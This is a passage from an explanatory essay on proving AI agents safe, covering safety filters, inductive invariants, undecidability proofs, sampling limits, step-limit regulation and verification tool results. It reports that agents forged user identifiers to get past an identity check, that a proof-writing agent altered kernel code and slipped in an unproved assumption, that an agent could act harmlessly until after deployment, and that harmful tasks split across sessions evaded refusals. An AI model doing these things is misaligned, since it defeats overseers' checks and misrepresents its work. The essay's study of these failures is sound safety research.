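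Intervening can also change the policy. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment by Tanmay Sah and co-authors on agents that handle customer transactions. A safety system blocked up to 94% of the agents' forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the system blocked one route, they tried others, such as making up user identifiers to get past an identity check. Records of unblocked agents wouldn't have predicted this. The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, so stronger agents may behave differently, and nobody has replicated the figures.

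### Which methods give guarantees

The survey by Dantas and colleagues covers the main ways of checking such agents. Several give guarantees, but each guarantee is narrow.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | Every run of a workflow fixed in advance obeys the rule | Plans the agent makes up as it goes |
| Theorem proving | A program meets its written specification | Behaviour that isn't written as a program |
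| Model checking | Every path through a model of the plan obeys the rule | Errors in translating the plan or the rule into the model |
| Runtime rules | The next action, or a short sequence, obeys the rule | Actions the agent hasn't chosen yet |
| Probabilistic monitoring | The estimated risk is close to the true one, given enough runs | Behaviour unlike the sampled runs |
| A language model as judge | Nothing | |

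Translation errors are common. In one test, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically correct 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. If a rule is mistranslated, a valid proof that an agent follows the translation may not rule out what the original rule was meant to forbid.

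Dantas and colleagues also grade the evidence for the field's main claims. They give ProbGuard's warning times their lowest grade because the figures come from one study in narrow settings, and they expect further studies to produce substantially different numbers.

The stronger guarantees in the table restrict what any model could do, and none of the guarantees comes from working out what a large language model will do in every situation. Agent-C, a system by Adharsh Kamath and co-authors, checks an agent's output as the model generates it and blocks any continuation that would break a rule about the order of actions. GPT-5 followed the rules 83.7% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it. It also completed more tasks, 70.6% compared with 66.1%, because Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

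The same approach would let the company use its file agent. A separate program could allow the agent to delete the last copy of a customer's data only if that customer's request for erasure is on record. A bound over all policies is then useful again, because no policy can destroy a customer's data without a request, and the agent can still carry out the requests that customers make. This works only if the agent can't create or alter requests, and the agents that made up user identifiers suggest that some would try.

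## How many steps ahead a bound must look

A bound over k steps doesn't cover step k + 1, whether it applies to every policy or only to one. Suppose the developer has removed the file agent's right to delete the backup but has overlooked a tool that schedules the deletion of both copies ten steps later and can't be cancelled. If the agent uses this tool at step 1, the data disappears at step 11, so an analysis with a horizon of ten steps finds no harmful state. Repeating the analysis before every action doesn't help, because the check before step 1 only reaches step 10, and the check before step 2 comes too late to prevent the loss.

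Physical systems have the same problem even if nobody schedules anything. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second each second, will hit the wall after 2.5 seconds even if it brakes at once. A check that simulates only the first two seconds of braking finds no collision. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a system can satisfy all its constraints now and still be unable to avoid breaking them later. Inaction rollouts let a penalty cover some delayed effects, but they miss any that occur after the simulation ends.

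### Ending somewhere safe

Control engineers solve this by requiring the k steps to end in a terminal set, a set of harmless states in which a known fallback can keep the system forever. For the car, this could be all the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. Like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, a *predictive safety filter* checks each proposed action. It looks for a plan of k actions that starts with the proposed one, avoids harm throughout and ends in the terminal set. If it finds a plan, the action runs, and the filter keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. If it finds none, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) can continue with the last backup plan and then hand over to the fallback.

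After the agent takes the first action of a k-action plan, the remaining k − 1 actions still lead into the terminal set. Adding one fallback action makes a new plan of k actions. So if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes this property as recursive. A search that looks at most k steps ahead therefore gives a guarantee for unlimited time.

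With a terminal set, too short a horizon makes the system slow instead of unsafe. The car needs 3.75 seconds to stop from 30 metres per second. A filter with a two-second horizon can't find a plan that stops the car from that speed, so it would hold the car to about 16 metres per second even on an empty road. On the file server, the filter would block any attempt to schedule the deletion, because every plan that starts that way ends in a state where the data is about to disappear.

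The guarantee holds only if the filter can override the agent and the model includes every disturbance that matters. An unexpected gust can put a drone in a state from which no plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* extends the method so that the system can recover from such states.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply similar reasoning to agents that use software tools. The harness is the program that receives each proposal from the model and decides what to run. Starting from the set K of harmless states, they compute the largest set in which the harness can keep the system:

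C(0) = K

C(n + 1) = the states in C(n) where, for every proposal the model might make, the harness has a response that keeps the system in C(n) whatever happens outside

Suppose again that the disk with the live data can fail by itself. K contains six states of the file server. The first round removes the two that have no backup. The second round removes nothing, because in the other four the harness can block deletion of the backup and so keep the server in those states forever.

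A harness that refuses every proposal also keeps the server safe, but it gets no work done. Zhong and Zhu therefore compute a separate guarantee that the agent will finish its task within a fixed number of steps. They also show that the state must include enough of the agent's history. In their most extreme example, leaving out a single yes-or-no fact about the history makes the computed set empty, even though a harness that tracked that fact could keep the system safe indefinitely.

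### Proofs without a last step

A safety filter has to keep working for as long as the agent runs. Sometimes the developer can instead prove, once, that no sequence of actions of any length causes harm. The usual method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- No action leads out of it.
- It contains no harmful state.

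If the system is in the set after i steps, it is still there after i + 1, so it never leaves. When the file agent has neither the scheduling tool nor the right to delete backups, the four states with a backup form such a set. The agent has four actions left, so the developer must check 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of state and action. None of them removes the backup, so these 16 one-step checks prove that the agent can never lose all the data.

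The same check would have caught the problem with the scheduling tool, provided the state included any pending deletion. The condition "the backup is present and no deletion is pending" isn't an invariant, because using the tool makes it false. Looking one step ahead is enough to find this, however long the delay is.

A true statement about a system can still fail the one-step check. "At least one copy exists" holds in every state the restricted agent can reach, but it isn't inductive. It also holds in an unreachable state where the data is live and the backup is gone, and from there the agent could delete the last copy. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, describe such a state as a counterexample to induction. The one-step check doesn't rule out unreachable states, so the developer has to find a stronger statement, such as "the backup is present".

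Another option is *k-induction*. The developer checks that the statement holds in every state reachable within k − 1 steps, and that whenever it holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. This doesn't help here, however large k is, because the agent could do nothing for k − 1 steps with the backup gone and then delete the data.

*Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2020) notes that a system described by a finite number of on/off facts is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant. Every safe system of this kind therefore has a proof of permanent safety, but finding it can be difficult. Su and colleagues describe a small circuit that adds the same three numbers in two different orders, in two stages, and should always get the same result. The proof needs the extra fact that the intermediate values also have equal sums. A person can see this immediately,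 but a standard tool that works with individual bits needs a number of conditions that grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

Su and colleagues use a language model to suggest such facts. A solver tests each suggestion and returns any counterexample to the model, which tries again, so a wrong suggestion can waste time but can't produce a false proof. With this method they proved that two processor designs, NERV and PicoRV32, fully comply with the RISC-V instruction standard, which leading model checkers had not managed to prove. For multiplication and division, they used the test framework's simplified arithmetic.

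### Why no procedure works for every agent

These methods prove that particular systems are safe. A procedure that could take any agent and any environment and decide whether a violation will ever occur would be much more powerful, but it can't exist. Part of the difficulty, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes, is that safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps. (Logicians write Π₁ for claims of this form and Σ₁ for claims that one finite example can prove.)

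Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a proof for agents that are supposed to accept correction and shutdown. The paper defines EVERBAD as the set of all pairs of an agent and an environment in which the agent has a probability above zero of ever violating that requirement. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program V always stops and correctly reports whether a pair belongs to EVERBAD.
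2. Take any computer program P. Build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P is running, and commits a violation if P stops.
3. Place this agent in a dummy environment. The pair belongs to EVERBAD exactly when P stops.
4. V could therefore tell whether any program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

Nayebi extends the result to agents and checkers that can consult the records of an oversight method, such as a debate between two AI systems. The records don't help, because the agent in the proof can consult them too. (The corollary classes the unsafe pairs as Π-type, but its proof shows this for the safe pairs.)

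*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows how to construct, for any given safety predictor, an agent that the predictor gets wrong. The agent runs the predictor on its own code, then makes a dangerous request if the prediction is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". The paper also proves that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe ones.

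These theorems are about procedures that must work for every agent, and Nayebi's proof also needs an environment in which the agent can commit the violation. Suppose Nayebi's agent runs on the file server without the right to delete backups and tries to destroy all the data if P stops. It may be impossible to tell whether the agent will ever try, but the 16 checks still prove that it will never succeed, because they cover every agent with those four actions. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to a class of agents that can be checked, but a developer can allow any agent and limit its permissions instead.

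### What a finite horizon makes possible

Nayebi proposes checking only the first H steps. An agent counts as safe if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly 0. Nayebi claims that a randomised program can decide this in polynomial time, so the time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the agent's description, and that the check can be done without revealing the developer's model or users' data.

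A finite horizon makes the question decidable if every step is sure to end, because a program can check every possible outcome of the agent's random choices. The claim that the question can be decided quickly is much stronger. Suppose an agent has a logical formula with 100 on/off variables. It tosses a coin to set each variable and misbehaves only if the resulting values make the formula true. The risk is zero only if no combination of values makes the formula true, and if exactly one does, the risk is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

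Deciding whether any combination of values makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem. A fast method for it would give fast methods for all problems whose solutions are easy to check, including many in scheduling and code-breaking. If Nayebi's proposition were true as stated, randomised programs could solve all of these problems quickly, which would be a major surprise in computer science. Sampling is too slow, since a tester would need about 10³⁰ runs to expect to see one violation.

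The proof in Nayebi's appendix shows something much weaker. The verifier runs the agent many times, for H steps each, and records 1 for each run with a violation and 0 for each run without. It adds random noise to the records to protect privacy, takes the average, and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4. The ε in the proposition sets the amount of noise and isn't a limit on the risk.

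The test uses only enough runs to put the average within 1/2 of the true probability, with high confidence. An average below 1/4 could therefore come from an agent with a risk of almost 75%, and an agent with no risk could fail. More runs would make the average more accurate but wouldn't change the threshold, so an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would pass almost every time. With enough runs, the test can distinguish a very dangerous agent from a fairly safe one, but it can't show that the risk is zero.

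Sampling can put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If each run has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5% when p is above about 3/N, so N runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/N.

| Clean runs | Risk per run excluded with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | Above about 10% |
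| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 3 million | Above about one in a million |

The careless file agent described earlier loses both copies in one run in 2,500. It has an 89% chance of completing 300 runs without losing both, and a tester would need about 7,500 clean runs to exclude a risk that high. Small risks also add up, so an agent with a 1% risk of a violation per run has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 runs.

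The limit applies only if the test runs last for the whole horizon and resemble real use. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives the example of an agent that behaves harmlessly until a certain date after its developer has deployed it. No number of test runs before that date would reveal the problem.

### What counts as a step

A horizon of k steps is also unclear until a step is defined. If each tool call is a step, one step can be a web search or a program that runs for a week. Franco and Gershenson give an example in which the agent makes at most two calls. The first runs a program on some input. If that program finishes, the second runs a dangerous one. For some choices of the first program, no procedure can tell for every input whether the second call will happen, even though the horizon is only two steps.

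A time limit on each call removes this difficulty. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable if there are also limits on how much text the agent can keep in view and on the size of the values it receives, and if the developer has a reliable test for dangerous requests. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again. Even with all three, the calculation can take impractically long.

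Steps are harder to count when agents can start other agents. If each agent may take 100 steps but can start a new agent with its own 100, the total has no limit. A meaningful count has to cover all the agents together. The state must also cover them all, so Nayebi's model includes a description of every running sub-agent in the state.

Checking each agent separately can also miss the harm. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and co-authors, who split harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless and gave each part to an independent session. The models refused 88.3–96.4% of the complete tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of the split ones.

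### Limiting steps instead of measuring states

Osogami proposes that governments regulate how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The state of an open environment is hard to define and impossible to observe fully, while the developer chooses the agent's actions and the agent can record them. Osogami also prefers this to limits on the computing power used in training, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because newer agents get much of their ability from reasoning while they work.

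The regulator would raise the limit one action at a time, allowing sequences of T actions if there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not an agent's internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the regulator would limit the total number of actions in the tree or network that connects them. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

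To get approval, a developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may carry out alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached its limit would have to stop or consult a person. The rule needs no world model or prediction of what the agent will do, and an auditor could check compliance from a log. It would also slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

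Even one step can do great harm. Osogami accepts this for an agent that can launch a nuclear weapon, and assumes that developers will leave such actions off the list. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its actions are too open-ended to check individually. That would exclude many coding agents, because an agent that can run any command has a single action with unlimited possible effects. PocketOS lost its data and backups in one call, so even a limit of one action would not have prevented the loss.

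Evidence from shorter sequences can also mislead. On the original file server, no single action loses all the data, so tests of one-action sequences would all pass, but two actions can delete both copies. Osogami's reasoning requires that every approved sequence leave the world in a state where any single further action is safe. Deleting the backup violates this requirement, but a tester can only discover this by examining the state, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

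Restarting the count creates a similar gap. The agent could delete the backup, stop at its limit, get permission to continue from someone who sees nothing wrong, and then delete the live data. Osogami's assumptions cover only starting states that would normally occur without the agent, and the server is no longer in such a state after the first session. A regulator could close this gap by borrowing the terminal condition from control engineering. The agent would then get a new allowance only if a check confirmed that the system was in a known safe set, which for the file server means the backup still exists.

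## Whether the computation can keep up with the number of states

The file server has eight states, so anyone can check them all by hand, but each additional on/off fact doubles that number. A server with 300 files, each of which may or may not exist, has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion.

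A short horizon helps, because the agent can't reach most of those states in a few steps. If each action creates or deletes one file, the agent can reach about 4.5 million states within three steps, which a laptop can list, but about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ within ten, which is too many.

Listing sequences of actions is no easier. An agent with 40 tools has 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible sequences of ten actions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need four months. That count treats each tool as a single action, but if every tool also takes the name of one of the 300 files, the agent has 12,000 actions at each step and about 6 × 10⁴⁰ sequences.

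### What the complexity results mean in practice

A cleverer method can often avoid listing every state, but probably not always. *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) considers systems described compactly by a small circuit that computes the next n-bit state from the current one. It proves that deciding whether such a system can get from one given state to another is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. Each state has only one next state, so the problem is this hard even when nobody has any choices to make.

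Checking whether a system can get from state a to state b in a given number of steps takes little memory, but it can take too much time. A program can try every possible midpoint m, checking whether the system can get from a to m in half the steps and from m to b in the other half. It splits each of those checks in the same way. With 300 files, the program never has to store more than about 300 midpoints of 300 bits each, or 11 kilobytes, but it may have to try 10⁹⁰ midpoints each time it splits a check.

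Limiting the horizon makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. According to *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*, finding a plan is PSPACE-hard in general and remains NP-hard when the plan's length can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. With that limit, a plan that leads to harm is short enough to check quickly, even if it takes a long time to find. If no such plan exists, there may be no short proof of that.

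These results concern the worst case. They mean that no tool is likely to be fast on every system, but they don't show that any particular server is hard to check. AWS's policy solvers, for example, handle a PSPACE-complete problem in practice.

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle, because extra time and memory don't remove it. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *ReachNN* that systems controlled by a neural network are at least as expressive as nonlinear continuous systems, so exact reachability is undecidable for them too. Roughly, a real number has unlimited digits, so a suitable nonlinear system can use one as the tape of a Turing machine. In practice, a tool may therefore prove safety, find a run that ends in harm, or report "unknown". A developer can sometimes settle an "unknown" with a more precise calculation, but can't be sure that any amount of computing will be enough.

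### Four ways to avoid listing every state

*Symbolic representation* describes a set without listing its members. For example, the four words "the backup is present" describe half of the 10⁹⁰ states. Tools often store such sets as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one fact at a time and merge identical branches. The tools compute each reachable set directly from the previous set's diagram.

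The saving can depend heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose the 300 files are 150 originals and their 150 backups, and the set contains every state in which each original and its backup either both exist or are both missing. If the diagram tests each original just before its own backup, it needs 450 tests. If it tests all the originals first, it needs more than 10⁴⁵, because it has to keep track of every result until it gets to the backups. For some sets, such as those that involve multiplying two large numbers, every order requires a huge number of tests.

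*Bounded model checking* answers the k-step question directly. The developer makes a copy of the state variables for each step and writes one long formula:

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (harm(s₀) or … or harm(sₖ))

For 300 files and ten steps, this needs 11 × 300 = 3,300 on/off variables, plus six per step to record which of the 40 tools the agent used. A satisfiability solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe a sequence of actions that leads to harm. If it proves that there are none, the agent can't cause harm within ten steps. Whenever a partial guess leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and rules out every other guess with the same flaw, so it can cover 10¹⁶ sequences without trying each one. The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps, k, but the solving time can grow exponentially.

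*Partial-order reduction* explores one ordering of a set of actions in place of all the equivalent ones. An agent that deletes ten different files can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same state. The analysis can follow one order through 11 states instead of visiting all 1,024 combinations of deleted files. This is valid only if the actions don't affect each other and their order makes no difference to safety. For example, an agent that replaces an old backup can write the new one before or after it deletes the old one. Both orders end with one backup, but if the agent deletes the old one first, there is no backup until the new one is written.

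*Abstraction refined by counterexamples* starts with a model that is much too simple and adds detail only where a false alarm shows that it is needed. Take the large server again, and suppose that two of its 300 files are the live data and the backup, and that the agent can't delete the backup:

1. The tool tracks only whether the data is live. Once the agent deletes the data, the simple model allows for the backup being missing too, so the tool finds a route to harm.
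2. It replays the route on the full model. The backup is still there, so the alarm is false.
3. It adds the missing fact, whether the backup is present, and starts again.
4. The agent can now reach only two abstract states, data live or data gone, with the backup present in both. This proves safety whatever happens to the other 298 files.

The amount of computation this method needs depends on how many facts about the server matter to the harm, rather than on how many there are in total. The method saves little computation if the harm depends on nearly all of them, as exceeding a limit on total disk use might.

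### How looseness builds up

For a system with continuous variables, the tool needs sets that are certain to contain every state the system can reach, and small errors in those sets can compound. Suppose a system's possible positions form a square, and each step turns the square by 45 degrees about its centre. The square never grows, but suppose the tool can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long, and the tool has to turn that whole box at the next step. After ten steps, the box's sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times too long and its area is 1,024 times too large. A tool that checked this box for obstacles would report many that the system could never hit.

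*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes splitting the set into smaller pieces as a common remedy for this growth, known as the wrapping effect. If the tool cuts the square into 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces, each piece grows to the size of the original square, and together they cover an area about twice as wide as the true set instead of 32 times as wide. The computation needed rises quickly with the number of variables, because halving a set once along each of 12 variables already makes 4,096 pieces.

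Storing a shape that can turn with the set, such as a tilted box, is often better and avoids wrapping error in this example. Neural-network controllers create a further problem because their commands depend on the state. Suppose a controller reads a position x between −1 and 1 and moves the system by −x. The system is at 0 after one step. A tool that keeps only ranges adds the position's range, −1 to 1, to the movement's range, also −1 to 1, and gets −2 to 2 for the new position. This computed range doubles at every step and reaches ±1,024 after ten.

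Huang and colleagues avoid most of this by replacing the network with a polynomial in the state variables plus an error bound, which preserves much of the connection between state and command. The Taylor models in POLAR-Express serve the same purpose, but Wang and colleagues note that tracking these connections takes a lot of computation.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The best public evidence on how well such tools work comes from an annual competition run by their developers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 results for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Four tools attempted 12 problems with at most 12 state variables each. The networks had at most a thousand neurons, and the horizons ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds, or from 10 to 500 decisions by the network. The table shows a selection of the results.

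| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved safety, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Control a double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, but CORA reported "unknown" |
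| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it in 227 s, but only for a smaller starting set |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The number of variables doesn't explain these results well, because the two hardest problems had only four. The cart's controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 decisions. For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. Simulated flights stayed stable, but the set of states CORA computed grew too large to be useful.

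Shrinking the starting set often allows a proof that would otherwise fail, but the proof then covers much less. CORA's proof for the cart used a range 40% as wide in each of the four variables, which is under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a range one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which is one trillionth of the original volume.

The tools also solved simplified versions of some problems. In the collision-avoidance problem, for example, they checked one pilot acceleration at each step instead of every permitted one. For one starting speed, CORA proved safety when the pilot chose the middle acceleration and found a violation when the pilot chose the worst.

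The way a network is trained can make it much easier to check. The competition included two controllers for a robot that must drive round an obstacle. One had ordinary training, and the other's training took account of uncertainty about the robot's position. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach couldn't verify the ordinary controller.

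Over the past year, the tools improved mostly in speed. The organisers reused the 2025 problems, and the tools proved or disproved essentially the same ones as before, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks in the competition are also tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of parameters.

### Sound bounds on a grid

The competition's tools start from a set of states and compute forward to find which states the system can reach under one fixed controller. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from harm to find the states from which even the best controller can't avoid it. This set is smaller than the backward reachable set used so far, which contains every state from which harm is *possible*. A gatekeeper needs this smaller set because no fallback can prevent harm once the system is inside it.

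The standard method divides the state space into a grid and calculates a safety margin at the centre of each cell. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) shows that this can make an unsafe system look safe. An existing tool labelled some states safe at a grid spacing of 0.3 but unsafe at 0.03.

Their alternative calculates a lower and an upper bound on the margin for each whole cell. The lower bound for a cell c is:

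low(c) = min(d(c), max over actions of min over next cells c′ of γ · low(c′))

Here d(c) is a lower bound on the distance to the obstacle from anywhere in the cell, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The inner minimum is taken over the cells the action could lead to, so it gives the worst case. If low(c) is above 0, every state in the cell is safe. If the upper bound is 0 or less, every state is unsafe, provided the calculation has tried every action. The program splits any cell it can't classify and repeats the calculation. It treats any cells still undecided at the end as unsafe, and it lowers the bound to allow for stopping after a finite number of rounds.

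Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a car steering round an obstacle and an aircraft evading a pursuer, each with just three state variables. Most of the splitting happened along the border between safe and unsafe states, but the grid still grew exponentially with each round. The time per round grew almost in proportion to the grid. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that Hamilton-Jacobi methods scale exponentially with the number of continuous variables, while many methods that push sets forward scale polynomially. Making a uniform grid ten times finer multiplies the number of cells by 1,000 with three variables and by 10¹² with twelve.

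### AI systems that write the proofs

A proof of safety can cover every state without listing them all. The inductive invariant "the backup is present" is as short for 300 files as for three, and checking it takes one step per action. For real software, the main burden has been the expert time needed to find and prove such statements. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original verification of the seL4 kernel at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

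AI made this work much easier in 2026. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, the statements of lemmas to prove. A separate program passed each attempt to the proof checker and returned any errors, up to thirty times. It also rejected attempts that left gaps or assumed the conclusion. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel and share memory, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 theorems in a separate library, of which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. People had already written the statements. Iris's existing proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

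*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a harder test, which was to verify a program from scratch using Claude Code agents. The program was xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The theorem covers every way in which eight processor cores, the devices and power failures can interleave, and it shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. It produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. After each change to the kernel, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs, so a developer can keep a proof up to date as the software changes.

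The agents still depended on expert guidance. They were poor at inventing abstractions, such as treating the disk as a tree of files instead of a collection of blocks. Without such abstractions, they sometimes produced lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a problem caused by a bug it hadn't noticed. At one point the theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. The proof checker still accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as written.

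A proof checker can therefore replace people in reading proofs, but people still have to decide whether a theorem means what they want. For xv6's main theorem, they have to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus the model of the processor. The theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, so confining an AI agent with this kernel would require a further proof.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar division of labour. AI agents wrote security software, including encryption code and a messaging client, and a prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. This took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand would need. For most of the code, the proofs show only that it runs without certain kinds of error, and testing and human review caught defects that the prover couldn't detect. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents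 also chose what to prove. With almost no human work, they produced over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

Language models can also suggest invariants for systems other than the processor designs that Su and colleagues verified. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that experts often need weeks or months to find an invariant for a protocol that lets many computers work together. The paper's tool splits the search into small tasks and, in each one, prompts the model for a condition that excludes one troublesome state. In each case the tool solved, the researchers then proved that the invariant holds for any number of computers, which a search through a fixed number of states could not show.

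This doesn't change the worst case. If NP and PSPACE are different classes, as most computer scientists believe, some safe systems have no short proof of safety for an AI to find, in any format that a computer can check quickly. But developers choose the software that stands between an agent and the world, so they can choose software that has a short proof. Proofs that are easy to produce therefore help most with kernels, permission systems and tool contracts, which limit an agent whatever policy it follows. They help much less with predicting what a language model will do, because nobody has a compact description of its behaviour to start a proof from.

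### What each measure costs

Penalties and caps need numbers rather than a yes or no, and calculating those numbers exactly usually takes more computation. The table compares them for an agent with 40 possible actions, using the most direct method for each.

| Calculation | What it needs | 20 on/off facts | 300 on/off facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether harm is reachable | One mark per state | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
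| Attainable utility, five goals | One value per state, action and goal | 2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁹² |
| Relative reachability | One value per pair of states | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| Ten-step empowerment from one state | One row per sequence of actions | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so it becomes impractical sooner than the other methods as facts are added. At four bytes per value, the table for 20 facts would take up over four terabytes. If the developer wants the penalty for only one action and nothing happens by chance, two forward searches are enough, one from the actual state and one from the baseline. But an agent in training needs penalties for actions in every state it visits.

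The amount of computation needed to calculate empowerment depends more on the horizon than on the number of facts. In a deterministic world, a developer who can count the reachable states doesn't need to go through the action sequences. With noise, the developer has to compare the probable results of different sequences, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by 40.

Attainable utility is the easiest to scale up, because the developer chooses how many goals to include. An exact table is still impossible for 300 facts, but a neural network can estimate the values for each goal, and the SafeLife experiments needed only one such goal for billions of states. But the estimates can be too high or too low. A network trained without examples of the agent deleting a backup may put the penalty for it near zero, so a limit based on learned values doesn't guarantee anything.

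Checking permissions avoids most of this computation. If the 300 files belong to a few accounts, a take-grant graph needs only a few hundred vertices and perhaps a thousand arrows, and a laptop can search it almost instantly. The search finds who could gain the right to delete the backup, without working out which of the 10⁹⁰ states would follow.

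## Whether a model can cover an open environment

A permission graph and a table of 10⁹⁰ states are both models, and a computer can search only what somebody has put into them. Three facts and five actions were enough to model the file server. An open environment also contains people, other companies' software and events that nobody has described. An agent with email and a web browser always works in such an environment.

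Many engineers doubt that a proof can guarantee much in an open environment. Defenders of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework have answered most of the engineers' objections, though some answers are more convincing than others.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics point out that proofs are about symbols. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021. The check showed that the design had no errors for any permitted input, but it did not cover short circuits, defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

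Defenders reply that a model needn't be exact as long as it is sound. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. They also rely on a monitor, like the gatekeeper's, to detect when the model is wrong. They are right that a proof needs only a sound model, but somebody still has to establish that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, and only measurement and experience can do that. One of the defenders' examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator. The simulator used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot won games, but nobody has proved a limit on the simulator's error.

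The sceptics also argue that the worst threats are too complex to model. Suppose a machine that makes DNA to order must never make a virus that harms people. Predicting the harm exactly would mean simulating a human body for years, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Defenders would instead predict whether a virus could enter human cells, since one that can't enter them can't infect anyone. A program could compare the virus's proteins with those on the surface of human cells and reject any possible match, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This approach is a sensible way to simplify the model, but it covers only one route to harm, and the protein predictions would need proven error limits of their own.

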